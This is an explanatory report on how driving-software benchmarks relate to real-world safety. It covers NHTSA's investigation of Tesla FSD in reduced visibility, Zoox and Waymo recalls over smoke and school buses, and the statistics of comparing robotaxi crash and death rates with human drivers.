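You and colleagues also used simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. In 60 runs, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road and had a driving score of 97.17, but it completed none of the 30 pairs. In one scene it scored 100 both when told to stay in its lane and when told to move to the left, although it failed to change lanes. The driving score in these tests measures progress along the road and doesn't reflect whether the car followed the instruction.

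### What simulators leave out

Every correlation in these driving studies is between two computer-generated scores. A planner that does well on NAVSIM will probably do well on Bench2Drive, but neither score has a measured relationship to crashes on real roads.

Simulated drivers are one reason for caution. Wang and colleagues point out that when a car cuts in closely ahead of another vehicle in Bench2Drive, the other driver may brake or swerve, which can cause a new collision that a NAVSIM replay would miss. But in CARLA a program controls the other drivers, and its designers decided how attentive and patient they are. A planner could learn to rely on them to give way, whereas some real drivers accelerate to close the gap and others are looking at their phones. Li and colleagues described realistic simulation of both traffic and sensor data as an unsolved problem in 2023, which was their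 reason for taking open-loop tests seriously.

Recorded images contain the noise and glare of a real camera, but they only show views from where the recording car went. A graphics simulator can draw the view from anywhere, but its images differ from a real camera's, a problem *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* calls "domain gaps in sensor fidelity". Some newer simulators try to combine the two approaches by building a three-dimensional scene from recorded images. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe one of these, HUGSIM, which can show the road from positions the original car never reached. However, its score still depends on the path the planner proposes, not the one the car actually drives.

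Sensor faults are harder to cover, because a simulated camera has only the faults that someone has programmed. The training data for Bench2Drive includes 23 kinds of weather, but rain on a simulated street is different from a worn wiper that smears water across the lens. Testers could apply the image filters from DriveBench to every simulated frame, and any resulting mistakes would then affect the rest of the drive. They would still have to know in advance which faults to include, how severe they should be and how long they should last.

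## Cameras in glare, fog and dust: the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

On public roads, nobody chooses in advance what will impair a camera's view. In October 2024, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating crashes of Tesla cars that were using the company's driver assistance in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla sells this system as Full Self-Driving (FSD), although a person must supervise it. The investigation centres on degradation detection, a system's ability to detect when its own sensors can no longer see well enough.

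### What Tesla has disclosed about the design

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, described the system in an October 2025 post, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces in translation. A single neural network receives camera images, the car's speed and other motion data, sound, maps and the navigation route. By Elluswamy's figures, seven cameras at 36 frames a second supply about 1.5 billion small image patches in 30 seconds. The network has to reduce all of this to two numbers that control steering and acceleration. Elluswamy considers it extremely hard to learn the real causes of good driving from so much data without also learning shortcuts based on coincidences.

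The network can also produce explanations in words and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the surroundings. Elluswamy wrote that a smaller version of the language-reasoning model was already running in FSD version 14. Tesla has not explained whether that model influences the steering or only describes it, so the company has not documented FSD as a VLM. FSD also differs from the VLAs in robots because it follows a navigation route instead of a written instruction.

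Understanding AI reported in late 2025 that Tesla had switched to a single network a couple of years earlier, close to the date of the fatal crash, so the cars in the earliest crashes may have had a different design. The older software also used neural networks to interpret camera images.

The investigation is relevant to VLMs because any learned driving system can share the weakness seen in DriveBench, where models usually mentioned damage to an image only when the question mentioned it.

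Tesla relies on the driver to compensate for this weakness. In a 2025 email to the company, Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, described FSD as a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road continuously. Topka also raised the concern that a new function would encourage drowsy people to use FSD. Warnings about poor visibility are of little use to drowsy drivers.

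### From one death to 3.2 million vehicles

Just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, two vehicles that had collided were blocking the left lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y using FSD then hit the 4Runner and one of the people directing traffic, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. KQED published this account from the Arizona police. NHTSA dates the crash to November 28, possibly because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time.

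Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* identifies the woman as Johna Story and reports that glare had also caused the earlier crash, so the conditions were hard for other drivers too. According to Futurism, footage from the Tesla shows it heading into the sunset at speed and veering left in response to a man waving at it. If the software made that turn, the cameras were still providing some useful information moments before the impact.

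Tesla filed the required crash report on June 27, 2024, seven months after Story's death. On October 17, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes and covers about 2.4 million vehicles.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six other incidents for analysis. Its estimate of 3,203,754 vehicles covers cars that have FSD, including newer model years, not just those that have shown the fault.

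In 2024, NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026, it described the defect as a failure to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver. A car whose cameras cannot see through dust may still avoid the second failure if it detects the problem early and hands control to the driver in time.

This differs from the agency's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, which ended in a recall to improve driver monitoring. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press that the Autopilot investigation had placed responsibility on the driver and never examined why the cars failed to stop for emergency vehicles.

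### Why an undetected car and undetected glare are related

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar environments, where the alert again came late or not at all. NHTSA found that in each of these additional crashes, FSD also "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its ..."

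The failures are linked because a report of "no vehicle ahead" means much less in glare than in clear air. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a vehicle ahead 30% of the time, that the software finds 99% of them in clear air and 40% in glare, and that it never reports one that isn't there. When it finds nothing, the probability that it has missed a vehicle is:

Clear air: (0.3 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7) ≈ 0.4%

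Glare: (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20%

The output is the same in both cases, so unless another part of the system estimates how good the view is, the car will drive as if the risk were 0.4% when it is 20%.

Warning the driver at the slightest doubt would produce more false alarms than real ones, because visibility is good most of the time. If the cameras are badly degraded for one minute in every 1,000, a detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Drivers learn to ignore such a warning, and a car that brakes at every alarm endangers the traffic behind it.

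NHTSA is investigating how Tesla handled this trade-off. In a July 2 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency made 24 numbered requests. In one, it asks about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether they made the system miss more real cases. In another, it asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons for that update are not public.

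In the letter, the agency also asks about two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct and incorrect decisions. These requests suggest that both components are trained classifiers. If so, the part that should notice unfamiliar conditions can itself fail in conditions that were rare in its training data, even if it scores well on its test set.

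### Tesla's update and the crashes nobody counted

Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The company concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim even for those three, because an alert that came half a second earlier could affect a crash without preventing it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

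NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, refers to an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla presented "direct photon-counting". Tesla claimed that this eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

Using a camera's raw sensor readings could plausibly help, but only in part. A camera normally converts these readings into a picture suited to human eyes, which can turn several very bright tones into the same white. Software that uses the raw readings avoids that loss. But a pixel that can hold 10,000 electrons will record 10,000 whether the light would have produced 20,000 or 200,000, and software cannot recover the difference. Raw readings also cannot restore the contrast that fog or dust removes before light reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, crash by crash, whether the feature would have helped. Tesla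 executives said in April 2026 that the company had also changed cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics.

The count of nine crashes for the years under review is also uncertain, and is probably a minimum. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of that period.

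Calculating a crash rate for glare, fog and dust requires the distance driven in those conditions as well as a complete count of crashes. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, but those figures don't separate miles by visibility. Tesla's general safety statistics, which Senator Markey's office (2026) called misleading and incomplete in a June letter, have the same limitation. If 1% of driving takes place in low sun and the crash rate there is ten times the rate elsewhere, low sun raises the overall rate by only 9%.

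### Distances and delays that a static score omits

In its July letter, NHTSA requested all messages, tests and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. The agency wants them because the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. This is a guess based on the title, since the document is not public.

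Some of the less prominent requests are more useful for judging benchmarks. Request 8 asks how far away the system can detect an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how far away the system can classify the object and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla must state the severity of the conditions in physical terms, such as visibility range or fog density. The "low", "medium" and "high" settings in VLM-RobustBench don't correspond to physical measurements like these on a road.

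Request 7 covers four time intervals: from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from first detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all, though it can list only those it has discovered.

The following example, which uses invented times, shows why these intervals matter. A car travels at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) on a dry road towards a stationary vehicle.

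| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Obscured view to recognition | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert to driver braking | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Braking at 7 m/s² | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 8.3 s | 184 m |

If the alert comes one second before impact, the car is 30 metres away and the driver has not yet braked. A classifier that labels 95% of foggy photographs correctly could trigger the alert this late or earlier, because its score doesn't depend on when it recognises the fog during the approach.

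Detection distance also limits how fast the car can safely go. At speed v, with a reaction time t and braking at a, the car needs this distance to stop:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

If glare reduces detection distance to 60 metres, a car that brakes by itself within half a second can stop in time from about 92 km/h. If the driver has to react to an alert and needs 2.5 seconds, the limit is about 59 km/h. Relying on the driver lowers the safe speed by more than a third, even though the detection distance is the same.

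NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so handing control to the driver just before impact doesn't exclude the crash. The investigation covers only conditions that the car can't remedy itself, so it excludes cases such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on. A test that adds artificial rain to an image without simulating the wipers may therefore be harder than driving in real rain with the wipers on.

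### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which arise even though no part has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality". A camera that works as designed but cannot image a car against the sun has a "functional insufficiency" under this standard. Malfunctions, such as a snapped camera cable, fall under a different standard, ISO 26262.

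A triggering condition is the circumstance in a driving scenario that turns such an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, or into a failure to prevent foreseeable misuse. In the Rimrock crash, the obvious candidate for the triggering condition is the low sun. It would have exposed the camera's limit, so that the software lost the vehicle ahead and the car continued at speed. If the degradation detector also failed to recognise the glare, that would be a second insufficiency with the same trigger. Safeguards that fail together offer much less protection than their separate failure rates suggest. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, both fail once in 10,000, but if glare always disables both, they fail together as often as that glare occurs.

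The phrase "triggering conditions" also appears in the July letter, but there it means the conditions that set off the degradation detector, not those that set off dangerous behaviour, as in ISO 21448. An ideal detector would respond to exactly the conditions that cause dangerous behaviour. If it misses one, the car becomes dangerous without warning.

Developers following the standard search for triggering conditions, test them and reduce the risk, including the risk from conditions they haven't yet found. The standard sets no universal list of conditions or pass mark, and US law doesn't require carmakers to follow it. Drivers already know about sun glare, so developers need to measure when it becomes dangerous for a particular car, at what speed and with what ahead. An average score over 15 types of image corruption doesn't provide that information.

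The analysis should also cover misuse. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these claims will be least attentive in the conditions where the system most needs supervision.

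### The argument for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced degradation detection as part of that change. Musk's best-known argument, as KQED reports it, is that people drive with eyesight alone, so cars should be able to drive with cameras. Human driving shows that driving by sight is possible, but not that current cameras and software match human vision. Human vision is also a low standard in glare, as the earlier collision at Rimrock suggests.

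A stronger argument is that a poor second sensor can make the combined system worse. When radar detects an obstacle and the cameras do not, the software must favor one of them. Older car radars measured speed and distance well but located objects coarsely, so an overhead sign could register as a stopped car. If the software relies on the radar, the car can brake for nothing, but if it discounts stationary radar echoes, it may miss a real stopped car. In messages to Electrek's editor, Musk wrote that radar "actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded in the same exchange that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but maintained that no such radar existed. Electrek, which is consistently critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution radar has been widely available for years, and reports that Tesla's engineers had warned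 against removing radar.

The earlier Autopilot crashes give Musk's argument some support. NHTSA began investigating them in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. Most of those cars must have had radar, since Tesla had only just begun to leave it out. The old radar evidently did not prevent such crashes, and it might not have saved Johna Story, who was beside a stationary vehicle. Radar would probably help more with a moving vehicle hidden by fog or dust, because the vehicle's speed makes its echo easy to distinguish from the road's. Other companies' robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras.

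Tesla's third argument is that it has a large supply of driving data. Elluswamy wrote that the fleet does the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which Tesla selects unusual situations for training. In one clip, filmed in drizzle, the car began to slow after about five seconds, before it was clear that a skidding vehicle ahead might bounce off a barrier into its path. Such data can teach a network to interpret what a camera records, but more of it cannot add detail that the camera missed. It might even teach the network to keep driving at normal speed when the camera is blinded. If a human driver can make out the road in glare and keeps going while the camera image is white, the recording pairs a white image with normal speed. Tesla could prevent this by selecting its data carefully, but it has not published how it treats such recordings.

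Elluswamy also doubts that better open-loop scores mean better driving. Tesla therefore tests new versions in a learned simulator, which generates the camera images that would follow each action. Unlike a hand-built simulator, it could reproduce real glare if the training recordings contain enough of it. But if the recordings lack a rare kind of dust, it could be missing from both the driving network's training and its tests.

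Tesla may already have the data to settle much of the dispute over radar. In Request 5, NHTSA asks Tesla for internal tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions. Comparing the same software with and without radar, in the same fog and glare, would be far more informative than either side's general argument.

### Status in December 2026

The investigation has not established a defect. Just Auto reports that the agency needs an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, but Teslarati notes that the analysis doesn't guarantee one. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could last until September 2027. Tesla settled the lawsuit over Story's death on undisclosed terms, which doesn't establish a defect in the software either.

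Tesla's 24 answers were originally due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes. The answers on detection distances and alert times were still due on August 12. As of early December, there appears to have been no recall, closure of the investigation or public release of the answers.

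Tesla now operates some cars in which nobody can respond to an alert. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3. That inquiry concerns how Tesla certified the cars under federal safety standards, not their performance in glare. If a Cybercab's cameras stop providing usable images, the car has to detect this and slow down or stop by itself.

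## Robotaxis with several kinds of sensor: Zoox, Waymo and situations the vehicle misread

Amazon's Zoox and Alphabet's Waymo both run driverless taxis that carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Their recall filings since 2025 suggest that the extra sensors solve only part of the problem of driving software failing on the road, because in several cases the car detected what mattered and then did the wrong thing.

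### What smoke does to each sensor

Smoke can impair two of the three sensors, the cameras and lidar, at once. Its particles are mostly about a micrometre across or smaller. That is close to the wavelengths of visible light and the near-infrared light that lidar uses, so the particles scatter both. A lidar pulse also crosses the smoke twice, losing strength each way. In the earlier fog example, about a sixth of a traffic signal's contrast remained at 60 metres. If lidar light weakened at the same rate, an echo from that distance would return with about a thirty-sixth of its normal strength. Dense smoke can also reflect enough light to look like a solid surface.

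Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass through smoke with little loss. Its resolution is low, so it should detect a fire engine but may miss a hose on the road. It also cannot register flashing lights. In smoke, a car with all three sensors therefore still gets some information about large objects, but loses much of the detail that would identify an emergency scene.

### The Zoox robotaxi at a fire

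On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to a fire obscured by heavy smoke and not yet marked off with cones. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the fire in Las Vegas. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted to NHTSA, the car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with a remote worker's guidance. First responders later put cones across two of the three through lanes. Nobody was hurt.

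The report contains no sensor data, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank. The braking and steering show that the software eventually treated something as a hazard. That could have been a fire engine on radar, flames in a camera image, or a lidar echo from the smoke.

Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) adds that the car could therefore enter an area of low visibility. The defect resembles the one suspected in Tesla's system, a failure to recognise that the view has become poor. Having lidar and radar was evidently not enough for Zoox's software to recognise this.

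Slowing down is usually enough in fog, but a driver should stay out of smoke across a road because it suggests a fire, with people and hoses somewhere behind it. A benchmark that counts the cars a model finds in foggy pictures doesn't test whether the model would respond differently to smoke.

Zoox notified NHTSA on June 25, and its safety committee decided on a recall on July 7. According to the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on July 8, Zoox had no software fix yet but had strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. It installed new software on all 105 cars on July 15. In a statement in The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026), the company said the update adds "the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations". Zoox has not specified those situations or published test results. It found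 no similar event in its records, but a fleet of 105 cars probably encounters few building fires.

On the day Zoox filed its first report, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a wider pattern. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. In the letter, NHTSA called these failures a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The agency also said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

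### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its visual stop signals. Waymo's cars often stopped correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why they then drove on.

The software includes features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. This is useful when a city bus is trying to pull out. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

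The first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo states that no collisions resulted and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians stayed fully functional. More lidar or radar would not have helped. A still-image test would probably have missed the fault, since a model could correctly identify whether the stop arm was out in every frame while another part of the system set the car moving. The priority-vehicle features had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so testing either part by itself could also have missed the fault.

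Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall, which covers 3,067 cars, on December 10. After the fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo's vehicles continued to illegally pass school buses. In a letter, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after November 5, when Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place. In one of those five, a student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the fix yet, because the installation took until November 17, but that cannot explain violations after that date. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 violations by mid-January 2026.

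Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had identified. It counted citations for one specific behaviour, while the district counted every pass it recorded, so some of the other passes may have had a different cause. One case from January 12 appears to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

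On a clear, dry morning in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The assistant made the immediate error, but the software, after stopping correctly, accepted a one-word answer as permission to go even though the bus had strobing lights and two extended stop arms. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't establish why the software requested help or what the assistant could see. Changing the priority-vehicle rule would not have prevented the car from passing the bus, because it moved in response to the assistant's wrong answer.

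In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix did not end the incidents, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards is much longer. Hypothetically, if there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.8.

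The public can't do this calculation with real figures because the total count is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an anonymous blog's summary of the filing. The blog also quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where at least some buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, but the period includes the summer holidays, and an unrecorded pass would not produce a citation.

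### Failures to detect and failures to understand

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether the car would have behaved correctly with a perfect list of every object and surface around it, including their exact positions. If so, the sensing failed. If not, the software failed to work out what the scene meant or what to do about it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes Zoox cars that could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right beside them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that could slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable on a higher-speed road. Another Waymo recall, which NHTSA acknowledged in 2026, involved cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed.

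| Case | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, person close to the car | Software could lose track of the person | Detection |
| Zoox, smoke | Software did not recognise heavy smoke in time | Detection, and possibly understanding |
| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | Car yielded, then moved to get out of the way | Understanding |
| Waymo, school bus on January 12 | Car stopped, asked, and received a wrong answer | Human error, after the car asked for help |
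| Waymo, flooded lanes | Car detected the water and slowed but did not stop | Understanding |
| Waymo, freeway construction | Car entered a closed zone and kept going | Unclear |

The construction case is hard to classify because the planned fix covers both detecting that the car is in a construction zone and avoiding entering one. A car may detect every cone and still fail to infer that the road is closed.

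The flood case is on the border too. Once the car has detected water, it needs to know the depth, which its sensors cannot reliably measure from above. A cautious driver stops because the depth is unknown. As a temporary measure, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, and NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by April 20, 2026. For the construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving. Both measures keep the cars out of difficult situations while the company works on how the software responds to them.

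These recalls are too small and uneven a sample to show which kind of failure is more common, and companies write the descriptions themselves. But the recalls do show that adding other kinds of sensor doesn't prevent every failure. Lidar and radar can help a car detect a vehicle hidden by fog or glare, but they don't help when the car has already stopped for a bus and wrongly decides to leave.

### What the VLM does in a Waymo

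Waymo uses a VLM, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes. The VLM works from camera images, alongside a fast network that combines data from all the sensors. Waymo's 2025 account of its driving model gives the example of a burning vehicle. The fast network may find enough room to drive past, but the VLM can send a signal that makes the car choose another route. Both networks feed another component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car, so the VLM influences the choice of path but does not steer the car.

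There is no public evidence that the VLM is to blame when a Waymo car misunderstands a scene. Waymo attributed the school bus fault to a change in how it predicts other road users' intentions and to the priority-vehicle features. Neither its recall report nor the NTSB's account of January 12 mentions a VLM. The VLM may have contributed nothing to these decisions, or it may have produced a correct output that the rest of the system outweighed. Finding out which happened would require internal logs of the VLM's output and how the planner used it.

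A higher VLM benchmark score would not by itself have kept the robotaxis from passing stopped school buses, because a correct description of the scene helps only if the planner gives it enough weight.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence in its favor. In December 2025, the company said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That matches a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer such crashes per mile, or about one-twelfth as many.

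Kusano and colleagues compared the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA with police records of human crashes in the cities where the cars operated. They restricted the comparison to similar kinds of road, accounted for where in each city the cars drove, and adjusted for human crashes that never reach the police. Waymo has to report even minor contacts, whereas two human drivers may exchange phone numbers and leave without calling the police, so a comparison of raw counts would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. A comparison with the national average would have a different bias, because city streets have more pedestrians and lower speeds than the average American road.

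Waymo employees wrote this assessment of Waymo's cars, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check part of the work. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, since those drivers are on the road, but it doesn't show that a Waymo car drives better than a sober, attentive person.

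A more basic limitation is that crash rates count only crashes. None of the school bus passes in Waymo's recall caused a collision, so a fleet could make such passes every week without changing its crash rate. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of alleged incidents in police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos. They included blocked emergency vehicles and close calls with pedestrians. Bryant Walker Smith, who researches autonomous vehicles, told CNN that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another. Waymo answered that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

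Both can be right. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people but obstruct more ambulances, a crash study will record only the reduction in injuries. Measuring the harm would require counting obstructions and near misses per mile, for both robotaxis and human drivers. Arizona lawmakers proposed requiring companies to report near misses, but the bill failed.

Some events appear in both kinds of record. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA lists one injury. The crash counts toward Waymo's total whether or not a human driver could have avoided it. One crash hardly changes a rate calculated over tens of millions of miles, but NHTSA can still investigate whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

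### Why deaths require 275 million miles

Injury crashes are frequent enough to compare after some tens of millions of miles, but deaths are much rarer. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated for the research organisation RAND how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they matched the US death rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of no deaths in M miles is e^(−rM). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than r, this probability must be at most 5%:

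e^(−rM) = 0.05, so rM = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

M = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation applies the rule of three to miles. Waymo has passed 200 million miles. Even if there had been no deaths in that distance, this would not show with 95% confidence that its fleet is safer than the average driver, because a fleet with the average driver's fatality rate would still have an 11% chance (e^(−2.18)) of no deaths.

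One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The count has to include deaths that were not the robotaxi's fault, such as when a speeding driver hits it from behind, because the human rate includes them too. The human rate also has to come from similar roads. The figure of 1.09 covers the whole country, including rural highways, so a fleet that stays on slow city streets should beat it even if it is no safer than the human drivers around it.

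It takes far longer to prove a modest improvement. A fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 44. With smaller numbers, chance could plausibly explain the difference. Large improvements take fewer miles to prove, which is why a 92% reduction in a common type of crash can be convincing after 56.7 million miles. But deaths may not fall in the same proportion as injuries, because a car could avoid most low-speed collisions with pedestrians and still make a rare, fatal mistake in a closed freeway lane.

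### Software updates and new cities

These calculations assume that the same version of the driving software covers all the miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and NHTSA put its pace that October at about two million a week. The release that caused the school bus fault is dated August 20, so the first 100 million miles could not have revealed it.

Restarting the mile count after every update would be too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. It would also be impractical. At two million miles a week, the fleet would need more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles, but the faulty release and the release that fixed it were 11 weeks apart. In 11 weeks, the fleet would drive about 22 million miles, over which even average human drivers would cause only about 0.24 deaths, too few to measure the death rate of a single release.

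A compromise is to give older miles less weight. If an analyst counts 200 million earlier miles at half weight and adds 22 million new ones, the total is 122 million. But the crash data don't show whether half is the right weight, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing what changed. Older miles might deserve almost full weight after a small map correction, but much less after the introduction of a new prediction method, like the one in August 2025.

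A new city raises the same problem even when the software doesn't change. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that Waymo was operating without drivers in 11 US cities in July, with four more to follow. Experience of yielding to pedestrians should carry over well, but experience in dry Phoenix provides little evidence about flooded roads elsewhere. A new city's miles are also too few at first to affect the fleet's average much. If 5% of a fleet's driving is in a city where its death rate is 3 per 100 million miles, and the rate everywhere else is 0.5, the overall rate is about 0.63. That is well below the human rate, even though the rate in the new city is nearly three times the human rate.

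Testing specific situations requires much less driving. If a release handles 3,000 varied encounters with stopped school buses without an illegal pass, its true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 such encounters. NHTSA has begun developing competency standards for automated driving, and The Star reports that Morrison wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends. A company could also repeat thousands of encounters in closed-loop simulation after each update. Such simulations might have caught the August 2025 fault if the simulated cars had waited at the bus long enough for the prediction error to appear. They would have missed the January 12 pass unless they also included a remote assistant who gave the wrong answer.
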